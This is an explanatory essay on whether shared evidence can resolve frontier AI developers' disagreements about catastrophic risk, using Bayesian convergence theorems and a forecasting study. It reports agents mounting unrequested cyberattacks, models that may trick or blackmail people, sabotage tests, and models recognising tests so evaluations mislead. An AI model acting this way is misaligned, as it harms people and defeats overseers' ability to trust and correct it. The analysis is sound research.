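# Whether Frontier AI Developers' Disagreements about Risk Can Be Resolved by Shared Evidence

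## What the developers disagree about

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. The leaders of these companies disagree publicly about how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, such as a deliberate epidemic, a long failure of power or banking networks, or a permanent loss of human control over AI. They also disagree about what companies and governments should do about the risk.

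Some of the dispute is about things researchers can measure, such as how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon. Shared evidence, meaning results that all the disagreeing parties can see and can check how they were produced, might bring the companies closer to agreement on these points. No measurement would settle other parts of the dispute, and executives often combine measurable and unmeasurable claims in the same sentence.

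The line between frontier developers and other AI companies is not always clear. At the end of September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The executives who met President Trump included Jensen Huang of Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Huang takes part in the argument about risk, but Nvidia does not count as a frontier developer because it mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models.

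### Terms the argument depends on

Arguments about AI and biological weapons are largely about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with doing the same task without it. Suppose 20 in 100 biology students can plan a difficult experiment with a search engine, and 30 in 100 can when they also have a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 10 extra successes per 100 students.

A model is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, and alignment is the effort to prevent this. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment (whether the system tries to do what someone has asked) from value alignment (whether it keeps to sound principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). A system that breaks into other people's computers to finish an assigned task may have goal alignment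 but lack value alignment.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, uses the word "alignment" differently. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, he describes it as making agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. Two executives could therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is aligned, but they could settle that disagreement by defining the word.

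Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which can then do that work better still. It comes in degrees. Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. AI development without people would be a much larger step. Anthropic can seem to contradict itself, probably because its statements refer to different degrees of self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted the company as writing that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist, though they "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry.

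A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies usually depend on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards.

### What the companies' leaders have said

Anthropic has published the most detailed warnings. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks "are clearly here" and named four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. By September he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But in November he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers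 build and test their systems, and that good choices can make it very small. He wants to slow development but considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable.

OpenAI's Pachocki wrote on 6 September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects to see AI agents that pursue their own objectives and find ways to bargain with, trick or blackmail people.

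The record for three other companies is more limited and consists mostly of short remarks that Huamani collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 September. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said that Amodei's direction was correct "for meeting this critical moment". Earlier in the year, he had proposed a standards body to test models in areas relevant to national security. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, wrote "Dario is right" and said he had long been raising the alarm. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI which is not under human control is "not worth pursuing". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called control of a system more intelligent than all of humanity "already an immense challenge".

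Meta's view differs from those of the other developers. In the August essay, Zuckerberg accepts that AI brings risks of cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of human control, but he thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies or governments, or a single AI system, will hold capabilities that nobody else can check. He proposes giving very capable AI to everyone. He writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, whereas a cautious developer would take nearly the opposite view of what is safe.

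These American statements mention the Chinese developers mainly as competitors, or as parties to a hoped-for agreement between governments. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a policy on severe risks. That signature is weak evidence of what its leaders believe now, and it isn't evidence of what leaders at DeepSeek or Alibaba believe.

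None of the remarks quoted above includes a probability of catastrophe. A leader who speaks of an "immense challenge" or a "critical moment" could believe the chance of disaster is 1% or 30%, so two leaders' estimates may be further apart or closer together than their language suggests.

### How far to trust the statements

Customers, regulators, investors and possible recruits all read what these executives publish. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) described the essay, which Amodei had published in January, as partly a marketing message, because the work that makes Anthropic's models safer also makes them more reliable and so easier to sell to businesses. Kahn did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies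 they turned down which practice persuaded them. These practices help Anthropic recruit whether or not its warnings are accurate.

The same suspicion applies to Meta. An argument that safety comes from giving AI to billions of people suits a company whose business is to reach billions of people. The commercial fit does not show in either case that the belief is false or that the speaker doubts it. But a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker is weak evidence of belief, and actions that do require sacrifice deserve more weight. Even actions need interpretation, though. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the next paragraph, he writes that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right collective choice. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's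 research programme would misjudge what he thinks the world should do.

People within the same company also disagree. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, undated and written by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, welcomes the leaders' proposals for outside oversight but argues that slowing down will not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. Experiments will therefore reveal "almost nothing new" about how models would behave unconstrained, it argues. If that is right, test results can reassure people without telling them anything about that behaviour. Pachocki's claim is weaker. He reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", but thinks researchers may be able to restore some of it.

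"Anthropic believes" or "Meta believes" is always shorthand for what particular people said on a particular date. Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) called AI self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and argued for systems that do research together with people. Eight months later, Zuckerberg said a company must spend a substantial amount of computing power on self-improvement or fall behind. The two positions overlap, since Zuckerberg wants people to direct most of the world's AI computing, but they differ on how dangerous self-improvement itself is. At Anthropic, an employee resigned over safety concerns a few days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

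### Five sources of disagreement

People who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about facts, priors, values, incentives or standards of proof.

A disagreement is about facts when some observation could in principle settle it. If one company said its new model needed an hour to find an exploitable flaw in a hospital's software, and another said a model of that class would need a week, a timed trial on the same software would settle the matter. Some of the companies' real disagreements are of this type. Zuckerberg expects that wide access to AI with strong cybersecurity skills will make computer systems more secure, because defenders will use it to find and repair weaknesses. Pachocki sees a "narrow window" in which to protect critical systems before capable agents can break into most other systems. Researchers can measure how quickly defenders patch and how quickly attackers break in.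 Often the difficulty is getting access to the evidence. Pachocki bases his expectation of continued rapid progress on OpenAI's "internal results", and a rival who cannot inspect those results has no particular reason to change their view.

Priors are the probabilities people give to a claim before they see a particular piece of evidence. Suppose two engineers read the same report, in which a model passes 200 honesty tests without a failure. Beforehand, one thought there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model was deceptive, and the other thought 1 in 3. The result should make both less worried, but the second will still be much more worried than the first. There is a similar disagreement about biological weapons. Zuckerberg points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money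 in it. Amodei thinks serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that models already pose. Both men have the same historical record, but they disagree about how good a guide it is once expertise becomes easy to get. Zuckerberg concedes that there are too few precedents to show how likely the danger is.

Values determine what people count as a harm or a benefit and how much weight they give each. Two executives might agree that releasing a medical model a year early would save 10,000 lives and would carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million. One releases the model because, on average, it would save 10,000 lives and lose 1,000. The other refuses because he considers an irreversible disaster worse than the sum of its deaths. No experiment will show which of them is right. Values also determine a party's decision threshold, the probability of harm above which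 it thinks a precaution is justified. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk, and someone who considers delay that harmful will accept it only to avoid a larger danger.

The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. This is a little unfair, since the essay has a section on keeping control of superintelligence, though the solution there is again a balance of power. The objection does identify a disagreement that is partly about values, over whether a monopoly on AI is worse than a dangerous capability in everybody's hands.

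Incentives are what a party stands to gain or lose from reaching a conclusion. They work less openly than the other sources of disagreement, by influencing which questions a company studies, what it publishes and how it reads an ambiguous result. They can lead two companies to different conclusions even if neither lies. For example, a company with a launch on Monday might get a borderline safety score on Friday and rerun the test until the score improves, while a company with nothing to launch would have accepted the first score.

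The developers also have a separate, largely factual disagreement about incentives. Zuckerberg argues that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to align their agents because people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He adds that competition and legal liability give each company enough reason to act on its own (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). Amodei holds that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest where customers notice a fault and suffer from it, and weaker where the harm falls on strangers or the customer wants the harm. Liability covers some of those cases, but courts usually act after the damage is done, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

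A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a party acts, and which side must supply it. Suppose testers find one alarming transcript among 10,000. One company holds its model back until its engineers can explain the transcript, while another releases its model unless someone shows that harm would follow. Both accept that the transcript is genuine. Amodei's June essay puts the burden on the developer. He argues that frontier models should be tested, as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to block the release of any that present unacceptable risks. Zuckerberg wants companies to keep reducing biological risk, but would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". He asks for less proof on cybersecurity, proposing that companies give unfinished models to the government so that it can repair critical systems before the models are released.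 The standard can therefore vary between risks within a single essay. It can also change over time. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, when the form of the risks was unclear, Anthropic thought it right to ask only for transparency.

### What remains once both sides accept a result

These sources are easier to separate if we ask what both parties would still disagree about after accepting the same result. Any disagreement that would disappear is about the fact the result established, and resolving the rest requires different evidence or something other than evidence.

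Two companies may disagree about whether a model is "too dangerous to release" even if both accept the invented trial described earlier, in which a chatbot raised the number of students who could plan a difficult experiment from 20 in 100 to 30. Suppose the experiment could also help someone make a weapon. The company that wants to hold the model back may think that people who can plan the work can usually carry it out, while the other thinks most would fail in the laboratory. A second trial could address that question of fact. How much risk a model adds beyond what rival models or the internet already allow, known as its marginal risk, is also a question of fact. If a competitor's free model also raises the number to 30, the new one adds little.

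Developers who accept the same evidence may still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. They may differ on how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack, because past attacks are too rare to show this and each company relies on its prior estimate. Even if they agreed on that number, they might weigh the chance of mass death differently against the benefits of medical research and open access. One company may also require the developer to prove the model safe, while another asks critics to prove it dangerous. A company's position may also be influenced by a product it is waiting to launch. The decision also depends on the form of release, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that anybody has downloaded.

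The test also applies to a real event. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei, writing in September, accepted that the economic damage was minimal but argued that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. In August, Zuckerberg had cited a security incident at Hugging Face, evidently the same one, as an example of how companies under attack use freely available models to repair their systems. The two accounts don't contradict each other. A fuller record of what the agents did would help show how misaligned they were, which is Amodei's concern. It would not show whether freely available models help defenders more than attackers, which Zuckerberg's argument depends on.

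## When the same evidence should bring people to agree

Two companies can read the same record of the Hugging Face incident and worry about different things, partly because they started with different priors. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, determines how much a result should change someone's beliefs, given their prior. Mathematicians have used it to work out when people with very different priors should end up agreeing.

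### One result and two starting points

Suppose two parties disagree about the claim that a certain model would sabotage its developers' work if it had a good opportunity. The sceptical party gives the claim a probability of 1%, and the worried party gives it 30%. Researchers test the model by giving it a chance to sabotage some code, and it does. Both parties accept that a model with this tendency would fail the test half the time, and that a model without it would fail one time in ten, through confusion or bad luck. The failure is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 5.

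Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or about 5%. The worried party starts with odds of 30 to 70, which become 150 to 70, a probability of 150/220, or about 68%. Both have followed the rule, yet the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 63. The table shows the effect of further results of the same strength.

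| Results so far | Sceptical party | Worried party | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 68.2% | 63 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 91.5% | 71 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 98.2% | 42 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 99.99998% | 0.001 |

Measured in odds, the two parties never move apart. The worried party's odds are about 42 times the sceptic's at the start and in every later row, because each result multiplies both parties' odds by 5. Each result therefore adds 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) to both parties' log-odds, and the difference between them stays at 3.75. Given that difference, the sceptic would need a little over two results to reach the odds the worried party started with. An observer who looked only at percentages after one or two results would wrongly conclude that the evidence had failed.

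Ten results multiply the odds by almost ten million, which far outweighs the difference in priors. This holds only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one result doesn't help us predict the next. Ten runs of a single faulty test do not meet that condition.

The test is also less informative when the model passes. A model with the tendency passes 50% of the time and a model without it passes 90% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or 0.56. This lowers the worried party's probability that the model has the tendency only from 30% to 19%.

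### Different priors and a shared stream of data

In a passage quoted in *Converging and diverging views* (2009), the physicist E. T. Jaynes describes the natural expectation that two people's opinions will converge as they receive more of the same data, because their total information becomes nearly the same.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when shared evidence makes two people's forecasts converge. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two people assign to events in an endless stream of data. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event after both have seen the same first n observations. Then dₙ → 0 as n grows, with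 probability 1 according to Q. If P ≪ Q also holds, each person assigns probability 1 to their forecasts converging.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two people watching one coin. At first, one expects heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. The coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. The stricter measure dₙ, which covers every event in the coin's whole future, has fallen from 0.99 to only 0.23. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias, as QuantEcon explains.)

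The condition is stricter than it looks. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that two people can meet it while assigning probabilities of 1% and 99% to the same event, but not while assigning zero and one in a million. No evidence can move an executive who considers an AI takeover impossible, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Nielsen and Stewart add that agreement "with probability 1" means probability 1 according to each person's own beliefs. Someone whose prior excludes the truth may therefore be certain of reaching agreement and never reach it.

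### A shared prior and private information

Frontier developers rarely see the same data, since much of what they know comes from internal tests. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who have private information but start from the same prior, p. Each learns something about the true state of the world and then has a new probability for an event A:

q₁ = p(A | what person 1 has learned) and q₂ = p(A | what person 2 has learned)

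Aumann proved that if q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂. Common knowledge means that both people know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof starts from K, the narrowest description of the world that is common knowledge between the two people. K divides into cases, one for each thing person 1 might have learned. In every case person 1's probability for A is q₁, because otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. p(A | K) is the average of these probabilities, so it also equals q₁. The same reasoning for person 2 gives p(A | K) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

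In Aumann's illustration, two people know nothing about a coin's bias and each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Reaching agreement is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other has made, because a figure of 1/3 might rest on one toss or on many. They then have to keep revising and announcing their figures until they match.

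Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example from Aumann, one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows both numbers. They can keep disagreeing because the second person is unsure whether the first knows that the second's probability is 1/3.

In principle, two companies could reach agreement by exchanging probabilities while keeping their internal results secret. They would need a common prior, and each would have to trust the other's stated probability, which is difficult when the other company has a product to sell. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when their priors differ innately. He also noted that people who respect one another do disagree about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

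### Doubt about what the signals mean

Blackwell and Dubins proved that people's forecasts of future observations merge. Two people can agree on those forecasts and still disagree about what explains the observations. For instance, both might expect a model to fail 40% of next year's sabotage tests, while only one thinks the failures reveal a danger.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analysed this problem. Suppose the truth is either A or B, and both people see the same endless series of signals, each of which is a or b. In the standard model, everyone knows how often signal a appears under A and how often under B, so its long-run share reveals the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues make each person slightly unsure of those frequencies. Let ρ be the long-run share of a signals, and let fᵢ(ρ | A) and fᵢ(ρ | B) measure how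 plausible person i finds that share under A and under B. Neither person rules out any share completely. After endless signals:

person i's final odds on A = person i's prior odds on A × fᵢ(ρ | A) / fᵢ(ρ | B)

Both people now know ρ exactly, so they learn nothing from further signals. They will still disagree if they differ on how plausible ρ is, or if the ratio is moderate.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a tiny amount of uncertainty can leave more than a tiny disagreement. For every version of the standard model, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to it under which the final disagreement stays above a fixed amount for almost every series of signals.

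Their own example, with numbers added, shows how this can happen. Person 1 is almost certain that the signals are informative and point to the truth 80% of the time, give or take one percentage point. Person 2 is equally certain, but puts the figure at 75%. Both allow a small chance that the signals are meaningless, in which case any share pointing to A is equally likely. If 80% of the signals point to A, person 1 becomes nearly certain of A. Person 2 thinks no informative source would produce 80% and concludes that the signals are meaningless. Person 2's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the prior doesn't change. Had the share been 75%, person 2 would have learned the truth and person 1 would have learned nothing. If their priors for A were 1/3 and 2/3, their final probabilities would stay at least about a third apart. Each would have predicted this at the outset, expecting to learn the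 truth while the other failed to.

Shared data can still bring people to agree, depending on how quickly each person's probabilities fall for frequencies further from the one they expect. In one standard family of cases, agreement breaks down if these beliefs have heavy tails, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if they have thin tails, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay very close over a long run of data before they diverge. Companies decide after dozens or hundreds of tests, so this period of near agreement may matter more to them than what would happen with infinite data.

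People can also reasonably doubt a signal because there is too much of it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were wrong.

### Tests that one side considers artificial

Safety tests of AI models are open to this kind of doubt. The sceptic in the sabotage example might object that the scenario was so contrived that any capable model would go along with it. In that case, a harmless model would also fail half the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 (50% divided by 50%), and the sceptic's estimate would stay at 1%. A thousand more failures would not change the estimate, because each would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

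Now suppose the sceptic is less sure and allows a 10% chance that the test is sound. The first failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. As failures accumulate, their combined ratio rises towards a limit of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because an artificial test would produce the same failures. The sceptic's estimate ends up at 1.1%. In this model, the ceiling is 1 divided by the probability that the test is artificial, so even someone who puts that probability at 50% can at most double their odds.

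A new test would shift the sceptic's view if artificiality and real misalignment predicted different results. Researchers could run the same scenario on a model that both parties accept as harmless. If that model fails half the time, the sceptic was right about the test. If it fails one time in ten, the sceptic has reason to accept a likelihood ratio of 5 and to count the earlier failures as evidence. Researchers could also remove whatever made the scenario seem contrived, by placing the same opportunity inside ordinary work or by searching records of real use. Sabotage caused by the staging should become rarer as the setting becomes more realistic, whereas a real tendency to sabotage should persist.

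Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared calibrating an instrument with three alternatives: repeating the measurement, measuring several consequences of the hypothesis, and finding theoretical reasons to trust the instrument. In their model, a long run of matching reports from one instrument raises no suspicion about it. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* criticises that feature and allows for instruments with a systematic bias. In both models, varied evidence is not always better than repeated evidence, but there are fewer exceptions when the model allows for bias. A second test does little to settle a sceptic's doubt if it shares the suspected flaw of the first, however different the two tests look.

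The worried party can discount results too. If models recognise when people are testing them, as the OpenAI researcher argues in a personal statement, a dangerous model might pass about as often as a safe one, so a clean record would have a likelihood ratio near 1.

One result can push two people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart show that, unless both people are already certain of the same answer, this happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher one. They imagine two polling experts who give a party a 5/12 and a 7/12 chance of winning an election. The experts then learn who has won each party's primary. The first thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 1/3. The second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate in the race and raises the estimate to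 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. A model's perfect score on hundreds of honesty tests could divide two companies in the same way, if one took it as a sign that the model was honest and the other as a sign that the model had detected the tests.

### From a probability to a decision

Even complete agreement on a probability leaves open what to do about it. Weather forecasters have a simple model of this choice, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out. A precaution costs C. Without it, bad weather would cause a loss L, and the precaution prevents that loss entirely. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Taking the precaution is cheaper when C is less than p × L, that is, when:

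p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the user's decision threshold. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers and 0.125 for authorities that grit roads in winter. On a night with a 10% chance of frost, the growers should protect their trees and the road authority should not grit, although both believe the same forecast.

Suppose two AI companies agree that releasing a model now carries a 2% chance of a disaster, which a delay would prevent. The delay would cost either company $1 billion. The first company counts all the harm the disaster would do, $100 billion, so its threshold for delaying is a 1% risk, and it delays. The second counts only the $20 billion it could lose itself, so its threshold is 5%, and it releases the model. Measuring the 2% more precisely would not make them agree.

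Evidence that changed the companies' 2% estimate could lead them to the same decision, even if they still disagreed about how much harm to count. A result with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise both companies' estimates to about 9%, above both thresholds, and a reassuring result with a ratio below about 0.5 would lower them to under 1%. People who disagree about the probability can also agree on what to do. After one failed test, the sceptical and worried parties in the first example put the probability at 5% and 68%, so both should take any precaution with a threshold of 4%.

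The threshold also depends on how much of the risk a delay would remove, a factual question that people can overlook when they argue about thresholds. If a delay would remove only half of the risk, the threshold doubles to 2C/L. Two companies with the same costs and the same estimate of danger may therefore disagree because one doubts that waiting would help.

### Too few results, and people who update badly

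Richardson's rule minimises average expense over many occasions. A fruit grower faces many frosty nights, so the costs and losses can average out, but a company deciding whether to risk a catastrophe may not get another chance. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example with 30 daily forecasts and a hazard that strikes on one day in 30. The average loss was lowest when the warning system raised a false alarm on 8% of safe days, but the best rate for limiting the largest losses was 23%. A party that cares most about the worst case therefore has reason to accept many more false alarms, and C/L alone does not capture that preference.

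Rare events also require much stronger tests. Stephenson compares a warning system's hit rate, the share of events it catches, with its false alarm rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a warning. For warnings to be worth heeding on average, that ratio must exceed the odds at the decision threshold divided by the prior odds of the event. With a threshold of 10%, an event that happens one time in 30 requires a ratio of about 3, and one that happens one time in 1,000 requires a ratio of 111. Few tests of AI models could come close to 111.

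The absence of disasters also doesn't settle much. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, a year without one is only slightly more probable on the second view (0.999 versus 0.9). It would take about 22 such years to shift the odds between the two views by a factor of ten. By then the models would have changed so much that the early years might be weak evidence about the later ones. For an event without precedent, nearly all the evidence has to come from indirect tests, and people dispute the likelihood ratios of those tests.

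Real people do not update their beliefs exactly, either. In a 1979 experiment described by Nielsen and Stewart, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies on whether it deters crime. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Aumann reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit their earlier ideas.

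Mild discounting of this kind can cause large errors when the evidence is mixed. If ten worrying results each have a likelihood ratio of 5 and ten reassuring ones each have a ratio of 1/5, they cancel out, and a person who updates correctly ends with the odds they started with. A person who gives the worrying results half their proper weight in log-odds, and the reassuring ones full weight, divides their odds by more than 3,000. Someone with the opposite bias multiplies their odds by the same amount.

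Yet outsiders can't easily tell whether bias made people's views diverge. Nielsen and Stewart note that psychologists have found rational explanations for some of the behaviour in such experiments, because the participants may have had different likelihood ratios. Two companies could remove much of the doubt by writing down, before a test, how probable each result would be if the model were dangerous and if it were safe.

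## An experiment with sceptical and worried forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought it might well do so. They spent eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute published its report in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

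### The tournament that came first

The institute had already seen a larger group fail to agree in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in the relevant fields. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasoning that would help others forecast better. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

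Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that two months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 project they designed partly to test such objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

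### Eight weeks of reading, calls and forecasts

For the sceptical group, the institute invited tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the worried group, it looked for good communicators who were likely to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. The 11 it found may not represent everyone who worries about AI.

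The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

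The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project and none raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's median rose while its mean fell slightly. The odds implied by the worried group's median were about 330 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start and about 210 times at the end.

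Some of this movement came from events outside the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

Scholars who join adversarial collaborations rarely give up their original theory. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them and asked whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs. It classed about 34% of the answers as reporting a change, 24% as reporting none and 41% as "complicated".

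### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different views of the world that went beyond AI.

To check for misunderstanding, the researchers asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. Each group gave the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The worried participants argued that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, that competition makes developers careless, and that instrumental convergence is likely. Instrumental convergence means that AI systems with very different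 final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. A person can restate an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, Alexander's explanation looks weaker because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds.

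### How the study scored a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that would take about ten minutes each to forecast, and chose four questions that would take about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

Each participant gave three probabilities: u, the chance of an existential catastrophe; c, the chance that the crux event would happen; and u₁, the chance of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out u₀, the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy:

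u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

A crux is valuable to someone if its answer is likely to move their estimate a long way. The researchers measured this on a logarithmic scale, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than one from 15% to 18%:

value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

D(a, b) = a log₁₀(a/b) + (1 − a) log₁₀((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here D measures how far a new estimate, a, is from the old one, b. In an example from the report, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives this question a value of 0.0045. A perfect oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% of the maximum.

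The first equation also limits the probability a sceptic can give to a large rise in their own estimate. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1%.

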